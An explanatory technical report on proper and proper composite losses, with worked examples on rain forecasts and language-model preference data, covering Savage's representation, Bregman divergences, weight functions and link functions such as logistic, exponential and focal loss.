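# Proper composite losses for training language models on preferences and probabilities

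## Probability predictions, losses and preference data

A proper composite loss is a training objective for models that output probabilities. It combines a *loss*, which penalises a predicted probability once the outcome is known, with a *link function*, which converts between probabilities and the unrestricted real numbers that a neural network produces. The loss is proper if, on average, no prediction gets a lower loss than the true probability. Developers of language models use such losses to train a model to predict the next piece of text, to state how confident it is in an answer, or to favour the responses that people prefer. The preference case needs the most explanation because the probability concerns a human choice between two texts, which the developer must then use to change how the model writes.

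### Losses and expected losses

A forecaster (a person or a program) states a probability p, between 0 and 1, that an event such as rain tomorrow will happen. The outcome y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. A loss is any rule that turns p and y into a penalty. For example, squared loss is (y − p)², so a forecast of 0.7 receives a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't.

One penalty reveals very little. A forecaster who said 0.7 may have had the probability exactly right and still pay 0.49. The useful quantity is the *expected loss*, the average penalty when outcomes occur with their true probabilities. Write η for the true probability of the event, ℓ₁(p) for the penalty if it happens and ℓ₀(p) for the penalty if it does not. Then the expected loss of predicting p is

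L(η, p) = η ℓ₁(p) + (1 − η) ℓ₀(p).

A loss is *proper* if L(η, η) ≤ L(η, p) for every prediction p and every true probability η. It is *strictly proper* if equality holds only when p = η. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2010) uses this definition. A loss that is minimized by the true probability for some events but not for others is not proper.

Nobody observes η, so a trainer adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over recorded outcomes, assuming that with enough data this average will be close to the expected loss.

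Statisticians usually call a loss of this kind a *scoring rule*, and they disagree on its sign. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, so predicting the true probabilities gives the highest expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat them as penalties and remark that "loss function" would be a better name if "scoring rule" were not already established. The choice makes no substantive difference, and this report treats lower scores as better.

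### An event with probability 0.7

Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.7, and compare four losses.

*Absolute loss* is |y − p|. *Zero-one loss* is 0 if the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability above 0.5, 1 if below, and 0.5 if the forecast was exactly 0.5. *Squared loss* is defined above. *Log loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Their expected values at five predictions are as follows.

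| Prediction | Absolute | Zero-one | Squared | Log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.632 |
| 0.7 (the truth) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Absolute loss looks like the natural way to measure how far off a forecast was, and it is improper. Its expected value is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, which simplifies to 0.7 − 0.4p. That is a straight line sloping down, so each step towards certainty helps, and the best prediction is 1. An honest forecaster pays 0.42 on average, while one who exaggerates all the way pays 0.30. The same happens at any true probability above one half, and below one half the best prediction is 0. (When the event really is certain, absolute loss does lead to the truth, which is why the definition has to cover every η.)

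Gneiting and Raftery prove a matching result for forecasts of continuous quantities. They consider the linear score, which is the probability density the forecaster placed on the observed value. With only two outcomes, absolute loss is one minus this score. A forecaster who believes that a quantity follows a standard normal distribution can expect a higher linear score by reporting a uniform distribution centred on zero instead, provided that it extends less than about 0.83 to either side. The linear score therefore rewards forecasters for overstating the probability of the values they think most likely, although Gneiting and Raftery acknowledge its intuitive appeal.

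Zero-one loss has the opposite defect. Its expected value is 0.30 for every prediction above one half. The true probability minimises this expected value, so the loss is proper, but it is not strictly proper because 0.51 and 1 minimise it too. A trainer who minimises it learns only which outcome is more likely.

With squared loss the expected value is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which equals (p − 0.7)² + 0.21 and is therefore minimised only at p = 0.7. The remaining 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no forecaster can avoid it without knowing more about tomorrow's weather. Log loss is also strictly proper, with its minimum of 0.611 at 0.7. Unlike squared loss, it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who predicts 1 and is wrong. Convexity explains why the true probability is the only minimiser for these two losses, and how other losses behave.

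Multiplying a loss by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, does not change the best prediction, as Waghmare and Ziegel note. Some changes that look equally harmless do change it. For example, weather forecasters often report a "skill score", the improvement over a baseline forecast as a fraction of the largest improvement possible. According to Gneiting and Raftery, skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. The baseline's own score depends on the outcomes, so dividing by the largest possible improvement counts some outcomes more heavily than others.

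### From weather forecasts to language models

The subject began with a complaint about weather forecasters. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described forecasters who were "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out what a forecast will do to one's score than to work out the weather. Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the squared score as a remedy. In his example it rains on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another does best by giving rain a probability of 0.3 every time, for a score of 0.42; saying 0.2 every time gives 0.44. The ten forecasts in his table, which did vary from one occasion to the next, scored 0.19. (Brier adds up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his 0.42 is twice the 0.21 of squared loss above. An honest forecaster's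 expected absolute loss is also 0.42, because both quantities equal 2η(1 − η) at any true probability η.)

Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of properness, in 1956, and with a general description of the proper losses for finitely many outcomes. In 1971, Leonard Savage made proper losses a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) extended the description to outcomes of any kind. Reid and Williamson then analyzed how learning algorithms can combine a proper loss with a link function when predictions have two possible labels. Preference training for language models uses the same mathematics. In the best-known example, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trains a language model on human choices with a log loss and no separate reward model.

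### Preference data

An entry in a preference dataset consists of a prompt, two responses and a recorded choice. Suppose the prompt asks the model to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. One response is short and simplifies a little, the other is longer and exact, and an annotator picks the short one. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, both responses come from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, which is training on good example answers. The resulting dataset stores the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not how close the decision was.

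Another annotator might have chosen the other response. Suppose that a hundred people saw this pair and seventy chose the short response. They disagreed without anyone making a mistake, because some cared more about what a child can follow and others more about getting the physics right. Even a single annotator may waver between two responses of similar quality and choose differently on another day. The recorded choice is therefore a single outcome of an uncertain process. The *preference probability*, also written η, is the chance that an annotator picks the first response over the second for that prompt. Here it is 0.7. It may be close to 1 if the second response is in the wrong language, and it will be about one half if the two responses are nearly identical. It also depends on who the annotators are and what instructions they have, so a "true" preference probability applies only to a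 particular way of collecting choices.

If each pair has one label, the training data contain only winners and losers, never a probability such as 0.7. The model has to infer the probability from many similar pairs. A strictly proper loss suits this situation. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem for predictions that depend on an input, here the prompt and the two responses. Under the theorem, the loss averaged over inputs and outcomes reaches its minimum only when the prediction matches the true probability at essentially every input. The theorem uses the average over the whole population of inputs and places no limit on what the predictor can represent, so it does not guarantee that a particular model will learn the true probabilities from a particular dataset.

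### Rewards and the Bradley-Terry model

To predict choices, a trainer usually supposes that each response has a *reward*, a single number for how good it is as an answer to its prompt. Nobody can observe this number. The *Bradley-Terry model* connects it to choices. If the two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that an annotator picks the first is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

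where σ is the *sigmoid*, the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It takes any real number to a value strictly between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.

If the short explanation has a reward of 1.85 and the long one has a reward of 1.00, the difference is 0.85. Since σ(0.85) is about 0.70, the model matches the 70 out of 100 annotators who chose the short explanation. A difference of 2 would give a probability of 0.88. Adding ten to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged because it depends only on their difference, so choices cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

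The Bradley-Terry model is an assumption about people, and data can contradict it. If annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.7, and B to C with probability 0.7, the model assigns each pair a reward difference of about 0.85. A's reward is then about 1.69 higher than C's, which implies that annotators choose A over C with probability 0.84. If they actually choose A only 60% of the time, no single reward scale fits all three probabilities. The preference probabilities are still well defined, and a loss can still be proper for each of them.

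Before 2023 the usual method was to train a separate network to output rewards. Rafailov and colleagues write its loss as −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the reward of the preferred response and r_l that of the rejected one. This is the log loss from the table applied to the Bradley-Terry probability. If the network gives the short explanation a reward 0.85 higher than the other response, the loss is 0.36 when an annotator agrees and 1.20 when one disagrees. The average of these losses, weighted 70 to 30, is 0.611, the lowest figure in the log column.

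### Why a trainer may want the probability

Someone choosing between two finished drafts only needs to know which is better, but someone training a language model must also decide how strongly to change the model's behaviour.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the product of these probabilities along a response is the probability that the model writes the whole response. The model in training, viewed as a distribution over responses to a prompt, is called the *policy*. The *reference policy* is the fixed model that training started from, normally the result of supervised fine-tuning. The standard aim is to raise the expected reward of the policy's responses minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. A positive number β sets the strength of that penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy could drift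 to responses on which the learned reward is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

Under this aim, the best policy's probability ratio between two responses is the reference policy's ratio multiplied by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write either explanation of the blue sky, and β is 2. If the short explanation is preferred with probability 0.7, the trained policy should favour it by about 1.5 to 1. If 99% of annotators had chosen it, the reward difference would be 4.6 and the ratio about 10 to 1. A dataset that recorded only the majority winner would have the same entry in both cases, so the trainer could not tell which ratio to aim for.

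The choice of loss can discard the same information even when the data contain it. With absolute loss on the Bradley-Terry probability σ(r₁ − r₂), the expected loss at η = 0.7 is 0.7 − 0.4σ(r₁ − r₂). This keeps falling as the reward difference grows, and because the sigmoid never reaches 1, no finite difference minimizes it. Training would keep pushing the two rewards apart even though 30% of people disagreed with the majority.

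Preference data can supply the right probability, but the trainer still has to choose β, and a small β can make the policy extreme even when the probability is right. Lowering β from 2 to 0.1, for example, gives the seventy-thirty pair a ratio of nearly 4,800 to 1. A policy also isn't supposed to copy the proportions it has learned. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should be aware of the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers.

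## Why the true distribution minimises a proper loss

In the rain example, squared loss and log loss both had their lowest expected value at the true probability of 0.7. Properness requires the same result for every true probability and against every possible prediction, but the table covered only five predictions for one event. For two outcomes, the proof needs only a little algebra and a graph of expected loss against the true probability η.

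### Predictions as straight lines

Fix a prediction p and let the true probability vary. The formula for the expected loss rearranges to

L(η, p) = ℓ₀(p) + η(ℓ₁(p) − ℓ₀(p)).

The two penalties depend on p but not on η, so the expected loss is a straight line in η. It runs from ℓ₀(p) at η = 0, where the event is impossible, to ℓ₁(p) at η = 1, where it is certain. Under squared loss, the prediction 0.7 gives the line 0.49 − 0.40η, and the prediction 0.6 gives 0.36 − 0.20η. At η = 0.7, their expected losses are 0.21 and 0.22. The lines cross at η = 0.65, and for smaller η, 0.6 is the better prediction.

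If we draw the line for every possible prediction, the height of the lowest line at each η is the smallest expected loss achievable there. We call this height H(η). Under squared loss, H(η) = η(1 − η), an arch that rises from 0 to 0.25 at η = 1/2 and falls back to 0. Under log loss, H(η) is the entropy, −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η), a taller arch that peaks at 0.693.

H is concave, meaning that it never falls below a straight line drawn between two of its points. To see why, take two probabilities a and b, and the line that is lowest at their midpoint. H is the height of the lowest line at each probability, so this line equals H at the midpoint and is at least as high as H at a and b. Because the line is straight, its height at the midpoint is the average of its heights at a and b, so H at the midpoint is at least the average of H(a) and H(b). The same reasoning works for any other point between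 a and b. It doesn't use properness, so H is concave whether or not the loss is proper.

### Savage's theorem

Properness concerns which line touches the curve at which point. A loss is proper exactly when the line for each prediction p touches H at η = p. The line can't go below H anywhere, so if it touches the curve there it must be a tangent. Write H′(p) for its slope. The line is then

L(η, p) = H(p) + (η − p)H′(p),

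and setting η to 1 and to 0 recovers the two penalties:

ℓ₁(p) = H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p) and ℓ₀(p) = H(p) − pH′(p).

Conversely, any concave curve H gives a proper loss if we choose a tangent at every point and define the penalties by these two formulas. The curve lies on or below its tangents, so L(η, p) ≥ H(η) for every p, with equality at p = η. For example, H(p) = p(1 − p) has slope 1 − 2p. The formula for ℓ₁ gives p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(1 − 2p) = (1 − p)², and the formula for ℓ₀ gives p², so we recover squared loss.

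This two-way correspondence is called Savage's representation, after Leonard Savage's 1971 paper. Savage called his version "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery supplied a rigorous one. Theirs allows an infinite penalty when a forecaster gives probability 0 to something that then happens, which log loss requires. Where the curve has a corner, several lines touch it without crossing it, and any of them can be used. Readers who look up the theorem may find a convex curve instead of a concave one. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains, Savage, Gneiting and Raftery used rewards rather than losses, and changing the sign turns the curve upside down.

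A proper loss is strictly proper when each line touches the curve at only one point, which happens exactly when the curve has no straight segments. Zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper. Its curve is the smaller of η and 1 − η, which forms two straight segments that meet at one half. Every prediction above one half has the same line, 1 − η, which touches the curve along the whole right-hand segment.

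Absolute loss has the same curve but is improper. Its line for the prediction 0.7 is 0.7 − 0.4η, which equals 0.42 at η = 0.7, while the curve is at 0.30. The lines for all predictions touch the curve at η = 0.5, but only those for 0 and 1 touch it anywhere else, which is why absolute loss rewards exaggerated predictions.

Weighting the outcomes causes a less obvious failure. Developers sometimes multiply the log-loss penalty for one outcome by a constant because missing that outcome does more harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows that if the penalty doubles when the event happens, the best prediction is 2η/(1 + η) instead of η, which is 0.82 for an event with probability 0.7. Every prediction's line is still tangent to the new curve, but at the wrong place. The line for the prediction 0.7, for example, touches the curve at η = 0.54. Reading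 0.82 as the event's probability would therefore be a mistake, though someone who knows the weights can work back to 0.7.

### Regret as a Bregman divergence

The *regret* of a prediction is its expected loss minus the expected loss of the true probability. On the graph it is the vertical distance, measured at η, between the tangent drawn at p and the curve:

regret = H(p) + (η − p)H′(p) − H(η).

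*Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes the same geometry. To put the formula in its usual form, turn the curve upside down by writing G = −H, so that G is convex:

regret = G(η) − G(p) − (η − p)G′(p).

Mathematicians call the right-hand side a *Bregman divergence*. It is the gap between a convex function and its tangent, and it can never be negative. The correspondence holds in both directions. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) includes a proof that, for two outcomes, a function is the regret of some proper loss if and only if it is the Bregman divergence of some convex function. In choosing a proper loss, a trainer therefore also chooses how to measure the distance between a wrong probability and the right one. (Gneiting and Raftery do not count the regret of zero-one loss as a Bregman divergence, because its curve has a corner and straight sides. The later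 proof lets the slope at a corner be that of any line touching the curve there, so it covers this case.)

For squared loss, G(p) = p² − p and G′(p) = 2p − 1. Substituting these gives

η² − η − p² + p − (η − p)(2p − 1) = (η − p)²,

the squared distance between the two probabilities. For log loss, it is quicker to subtract the expected losses directly:

−η ln p − (1 − η) ln(1 − p) + η ln η + (1 − η) ln(1 − η) = η ln(η/p) + (1 − η) ln((1 − η)/(1 − p)).

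This is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution is from another. Unlike squared distance, it changes when the truth and the prediction are swapped. Predicting 0.89 for an event with probability 0.99 gives a divergence of 0.081, but predicting 0.99 for an event with probability 0.89 gives 0.169, so in this case it penalises overconfidence about twice as much as the same amount of caution. Savage showed, as Gneiting and Raftery report, that for two outcomes a symmetric regret has to be a multiple of the squared distance, so squared loss is the only proper loss that penalises errors symmetrically, apart from harmless rescalings.

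Splitting the expected loss into H(η) and regret also helps with interpreting training results. H(η) depends on how evenly people divide over a pair of responses, not on the model, so if two models predict choices on the same pairs, the difference between their expected losses equals the difference between their average regrets. One model's loss on its own is harder to interpret. An average log loss of 0.63 could come from an excellent model on pairs where people split between sixty-forty and seventy-thirty, or from a poor model on pairs where nearly everyone agrees.

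### The weight function

Training usually proceeds by small steps that follow the slope of the loss, so it matters how the expected loss changes as the prediction moves. Suppose that H is smooth, and differentiate H(p) + (η − p)H′(p) with respect to p. The first term contributes H′(p). The second contributes −H′(p) + (η − p)H″(p). The two copies of H′(p) cancel, which leaves

∂L/∂p = (p − η) w(p), where w(p) = −H″(p).

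The function w is the *weight function*. It is never negative, because H is concave. The derivative is therefore negative or zero when the prediction is too low, and positive or zero when it is too high. Moving a single prediction toward the true probability never raises the expected loss, although the slope can vanish where the weight is zero.

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, derive the weight from the penalties instead. For a smooth proper loss,

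w(p) = −ℓ₁′(p)/(1 − p) = ℓ₀′(p)/p,

and this gives a quick test, since a loss for which the two fractions differ is improper. Squared loss passes with w(p) = 2 everywhere. (Buja and colleagues list it as 1, leaving out a constant factor that changes nothing of substance.) Log loss passes with w(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at one half, 4.8 at 0.7 and 101 at 0.99.

Buja and colleagues apply the test to losses of the form |y − p|ʳ, and only r = 2 passes. Losses with nearby exponents look much like squared loss but still give the wrong answer. For an event with probability 0.7, the best prediction is about 0.60 when r = 3 and about 0.84 when r = 1.5. The best prediction moves towards one half as r increases and towards certainty as r decreases, reaching 1 for this event at r = 1, which is absolute loss.

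By the same formula, the derivative of the loss for a single outcome y is (p − y)w(p). Under log loss at a prediction of 0.7, each rainy day has a derivative of −1.43, which pushes the prediction up, and each dry day has a derivative of 3.33, which pushes it down. It rains on 70% of days, so the average upward push is 0.7 × 1.43 and the average downward push is 0.3 × 3.33. Both equal 1, so they cancel. Under absolute loss every push has size 1 whatever the prediction, so the rainy days always outweigh the dry ones and the prediction keeps rising.

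### Strictness and decision thresholds

Adding up the derivative between the truth and the prediction gives the regret in terms of the weight:

regret = ∫ (t − η) w(t) dt, with t running from η to p.

Buja and colleagues interpret this integral through decisions. For example, each person might carry an umbrella whenever the forecast probability of rain is above a personal threshold t. For that person, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of t, and getting wet has a loss of 1 − t. If the true probability of rain is η, the expected loss is η(1 − t) without the umbrella and (1 − η)t with it. The first exceeds the second by η − t, so taking the umbrella is better when η is greater than t.

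Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the forecast is 0.6. A person with a threshold of 0.65 wrongly leaves the umbrella at home and loses 0.05 on average. People with thresholds below 0.6 or above 0.7 make the same choice they would with a perfect forecast, so they lose nothing. The regret is the total of these losses over thresholds between 0.6 and 0.7, weighted by w(t). In this sense, every proper loss is a mixture of simple decision problems.

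The loss is therefore strictly proper exactly when every open interval of thresholds has some weight. Any gap between prediction and truth then contains thresholds with weight, so the regret is positive. If some open interval had no weight, a prediction and a truth inside it could differ with zero regret. The weight may still fall to zero at an isolated point, since a single point contains no open interval. Gneiting and Raftery state this condition as part of a theorem by Mark Schervish, which also covers losses with weight concentrated at single points but requires the penalties to be continuous from one side. *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) gives a version for two outcomes that requires neither continuity nor derivatives.

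Zero-one loss has all its weight at one half, where the slope of its curve drops from 1 to −1. The weight equals the size of the drop, 2. If the true probability is 0.7, predictions of 0.51 and 1 both have zero regret, because no weight lies between either of them and 0.7. A prediction of 0.4 is on the other side of one half, so its regret is 2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.4.

A strictly proper loss can still barely penalise some errors. Buja and colleagues propose a family of losses with weight p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1), where the trainer chooses α and β. Setting both to 1 gives squared loss, and setting both to 0 gives log loss. As both grow, with suitable rescaling, the weight concentrates around one half and the loss approaches zero-one loss. When both are 20, the loss is still strictly proper because the weight is positive everywhere between 0 and 1. But nearly all of the weight lies between 0.3 and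 0.7, so where the truth is 0.9, a model that predicts 0.8 has almost the same expected loss as one that predicts 0.9. With a finite dataset, noise in the outcomes could easily hide a difference that small.

### Same minimiser, different rankings

The regret from an error depends on where the error occurs, as the following table shows for four proper losses. The third is *boosting loss*, which Buja and colleagues derived from boosting, a training method that combines many simple classifiers. Its penalty is √((1 − p)/p) if the event happens and √(p/(1 − p)) if it does not.

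| Truth | Prediction | Squared | Log | Boosting | Zero-one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.023 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.090 | 0.184 | 0.186 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.177 | 0 |
| 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.169 | 0.558 | 0 |

An error of 0.1 always costs 0.010 under squared loss. Under log loss it costs 0.022 when the prediction is 0.6 and the truth 0.7, and nearly four times as much when the prediction is 0.89 and the truth 0.99. The weight function accounts for this. Close to the truth, the regret is about half the weight times the squared error, and log loss has far more weight near 0 and 1 than in the middle. (The approximation is good at 0.7, where it gives 0.024 instead of 0.022. It is useless for an error of 0.1 at 0.99, because the weight falls from 101 to about 10 over that distance.)

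The choice of loss can therefore change which of two imperfect models ranks higher. Suppose that half of the pairs in a dataset resemble the two explanations of the blue sky, with a preference probability of 0.7, and that in the other half one response is in the wrong language, so the probability is 0.99. Model A predicts 0.55 for the first kind and the correct 0.99 for the second. Model B predicts the correct 0.7 for the first kind and 0.89 for the second. B has the lower average regret under squared loss (0.005 against 0.011), but A has the lower average regret under log loss (0.024 against 0.041). More data won't resolve the disagreement, because these are expected values. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper losses rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and conclude that the loss has to suit the application.

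A trainer who wants to turn probabilities into a policy has good reason to prefer log loss. In the earlier example with β = 2, a preference probability of 0.99 called for a ratio of about 10 to 1, but model B's 0.89 leads to 2.8 to 1. Model A's mistake changes a ratio of 1.5 to 1 into 1.1 to 1, a smaller distortion. A product team that only wants to know how often users will pick the first of two drafts might reasonably prefer squared loss and model B.

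Heavy weight near 0 and 1 can also cause problems. Buja and colleagues warn that log loss relies heavily on extreme probability estimates, which has caused trouble in logistic regression, a simple and widely used model for two outcomes. Boosting loss puts even more weight on the extremes, and they think boosting most likely succeeds in spite of it. In their view, boosting loss is harmless when a flexible model is used for classification, but it is no better than log loss for fitting linear models.

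### From the theorem to a trained model

The theorem concerns the expected loss and assumes that the prediction can be chosen freely. A trainer has only a finite set of records and a neural network, so interpreting the network's outputs as true probabilities requires several further assumptions.

The outcomes have to come from the distribution of interest. If 70% of the hired annotators prefer the short explanation of the blue sky but 90% of ten-year-olds would, training on the annotators' choices with a strictly proper loss leads to 0.7. The training loss will not show the mismatch if the developer wanted to predict the ten-year-olds' preferences.

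Recovering the true probability also requires enough data. The tangent argument works for any η, including the observed frequency in a dataset. If 64 out of 100 annotators chose the short explanation, the prediction with the lowest average loss on those records is 0.64 under both squared loss and log loss. With 100 independent choices and a true probability of 0.7, the observed frequency is typically off by about 0.05, which gives a regret of about 0.005 for log loss and 0.002 for squared loss. Both regrets shrink in inverse proportion to the number of choices. Gneiting and Raftery describe the general result that when a parametric model contains the true distribution, minimising the average of a strictly proper loss leads to the true parameters as the sample grows. Waghmare and Ziegel add that proper losses behave differently from one another in finite samples, even though they agree in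 the limit.

With a single choice per pair, the observed frequency is either 0 or 1. A network that could memorise every pair separately would get its lowest training loss by assigning probability 1 to each observed choice. A network can learn a probability such as 0.7 only if it treats similar pairs alike.

The network must be flexible enough to express the true probabilities, which is why Buja and colleagues assume a "sufficiently rich function class". If it isn't, training will produce a compromise, and the weight function affects which one. The guarantee has the same form with more than two outcomes. Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026) note in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* that a strictly proper score is best in expectation only when the model's distribution matches the data's.

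The guarantee also assumes that the forecaster minimises the average penalty. Training algorithms are designed to do this, but people may not. A risk-averse forecaster who is paid according to a score may report a forecast that differs from their belief to make the payment less variable. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) addresses this case by applying Savage's representation to the utility of each payment instead of the payment itself.

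Finally, the optimisation has to reach the minimum of the average loss. The derivative (p − η)w(p) rules out false minima for a single prediction that can move freely, but a network's predictions all depend on the same parameters, so a step that improves the prediction for the blue-sky pair may worsen another pair's. Training can stall, or the trainer can stop it, well before the minimum.

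## How a link function turns model scores into probabilities

In the weight-function argument, training could adjust the prediction p directly. But a neural network produces a *score* v, which can be any real number, such as −3 or 12. A trainer could put the score into squared loss, but Buja and colleagues warn that the estimates then often fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Log loss is undefined for negative predictions. The trainer therefore needs a rule that assigns a probability to every score.

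### Proper composite losses

A link function ψ is an invertible map from probabilities to scores, and its inverse ψ⁻¹ turns scores into probabilities. The most familiar link is the *log-odds*, or *logit*,

ψ(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)),

whose inverse is the sigmoid σ. It pairs a probability of one half with a score of 0, 0.7 with 0.85, 0.99 with 4.60 and 0.01 with −4.60.

A composite loss applies the inverse link to a score and then penalises the resulting probability. The penalty is ℓ₁(ψ⁻¹(v)) if the event happens and ℓ₀(ψ⁻¹(v)) if it does not. Reid and Williamson call this a *proper composite loss* when ℓ is proper. If ℓ is strictly proper, only the score v = ψ(η) minimises the expected loss, and the inverse link converts it back to η. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) gives the definition for pairs of responses, where the converted score is the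 preference probability.

*Logistic loss*, a standard choice for binary classifiers, combines log loss with the log-odds link. Substituting p = σ(v) into log loss gives a penalty of ln(1 + e^(−v)) if the event happens and ln(1 + e^v) if it doesn't. The reward-model loss −log σ(r_w − r_l) is logistic loss with the reward difference r_w − r_l as the score v.

The regret of a predicted probability does not depend on the link. Reid and Williamson show that the regret of a proper composite loss is the Bregman divergence between η and ψ⁻¹(v), so the earlier table of regrets holds whichever link produced the predictions. For the usual losses, a small regret also guarantees a small error. Mey and Loog (2020), in *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation*, prove that under log loss the error |η − p| is at most the square root of half the regret. A regret of 0.005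 therefore means the prediction is within 0.05 of the true probability.

Next-token prediction has many possible outcomes instead of two. *Composite Multiclass Losses* (Williamson, Vernet and Reid, 2016) extends the construction to that case.

### Finding the link that fits a loss

Many losses are written as functions of a score v, not of a probability. Often a single function φ gives the penalty for both outcomes, φ(v) if the event happens and φ(−v) if it does not. The input to φ is called the *signed score*, and it is positive when the score points to the outcome that occurred. What probability does a score of 0.85 represent under such a loss?

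Suppose φ is differentiable. The expected loss is

ηφ(v) + (1 − η)φ(−v),

and its derivative with respect to v is ηφ′(v) − (1 − η)φ′(−v). At the best score the derivative is zero, so ηφ′(v) = (1 − η)φ′(−v). Solving for η gives

η = φ′(−v) / (φ′(−v) + φ′(v)).

If v is the best score, the event's true probability must equal the right-hand side. Reid and Williamson prove that φ gives a proper composite loss exactly when the inverse link is this expression, although more than one link may fit where φ is flat. The expression must also take different values at different scores, so that each probability corresponds to only one score. Hinge loss, which is used to train support vector machines, has no link that makes it strictly proper.

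Reversing the sign of v in the formula turns p into 1 − p. This suits preference data, because swapping the two explanations of the blue sky reverses the sign of the score and should turn 0.7 into 0.3. Other problems lack this symmetry, and *GEV-Canonical Regression for Accurate Binary Class Probability Estimation* discusses asymmetric links for data in which one outcome is rare, so that mistakes on the rare outcome carry a different penalty. Reid and Williamson's general formula for two unrelated penalties λ₁(v) and λ₀(v) is p = λ₀′(v)/(λ₀′(v) − λ₁′(v)).

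For logistic loss, φ′(v) = −σ(−v) and φ′(−v) = −σ(v). These add up to −1, so the formula returns σ(v), as it should.

For *exponential loss*, φ(v) = e^(−v), the derivatives are −e^(−v) and −e^v, and the formula gives

e^v / (e^v + e^(−v)) = 1/(1 + e^(−2v)) = σ(2v).

The best score is therefore half the log-odds, which is 0.42 for an event with probability 0.7. Boosting minimises exponential loss. Substituting half the log-odds for v in e^(−v) gives √((1 − p)/p), which is how Buja and colleagues obtained the boosting loss in the table of regrets.

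### Reading scores with the wrong link

Software often applies a sigmoid to the final score, whatever loss the model was trained with. Under exponential loss, this gives a probability too close to one half, because the best score is only half the log-odds. The following table gives the sigmoid's output at the best score for three losses. The third, *focal loss*, multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual outcome, so that examples the model already predicts well count for less. The table uses k = 2.

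| True probability | Logistic | Exponential | Focal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

More data won't correct these errors, because the table assumes that training has already found the best scores. They also carry over to the policy. In the earlier example with β = 2 and a preference probability of 0.99, a trainer who treats the exponential-loss score of 2.30 as the reward difference gets a ratio of about 3 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

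Doubling the score corrects for exponential loss. In *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, Zellinger (2024) gives the odds as e^v under logistic loss and e^(2v) under exponential loss. Focal loss needs a more complicated correction. In *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) prove that with two outcomes its minimiser is always underconfident, except when the true probability is 0, one half or 1. They also derive a formula that recovers the true probability and matches Reid and Williamson's for two outcomes. With more than two outcomes, focal loss can also produce overconfidence.

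*Temperature scaling*, a common fix for miscalibrated classifiers, divides all scores by one fitted constant. That would be enough for exponential loss, where the right constant is one half, but not for focal loss. Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial problem with three outcomes and known probabilities, and temperature scaling left the outputs far from those probabilities. Their own formula brought the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two almost to zero.

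In tests on real images, the formula greatly improved the match between confidence and accuracy for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, but worsened it under standard training for CIFAR10, a smaller dataset of photographs. Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggest that large networks overfit the labels and become overconfident, so they never reach the minimiser that the formula assumes. Focal loss lowers confidence, so the two errors can partly cancel. On CIFAR10, the best k was 0 for their smallest network and 2 for their largest. A developer may therefore get good probabilities from an improper reading, but only by tuning k to the network and the dataset.

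*Calm Composite Losses* (Bao and Charoenphakdee, 2025) identifies several losses that, like focal loss, are improper when a trainer reads the usual outputs as probabilities but strictly proper composite with the right link.

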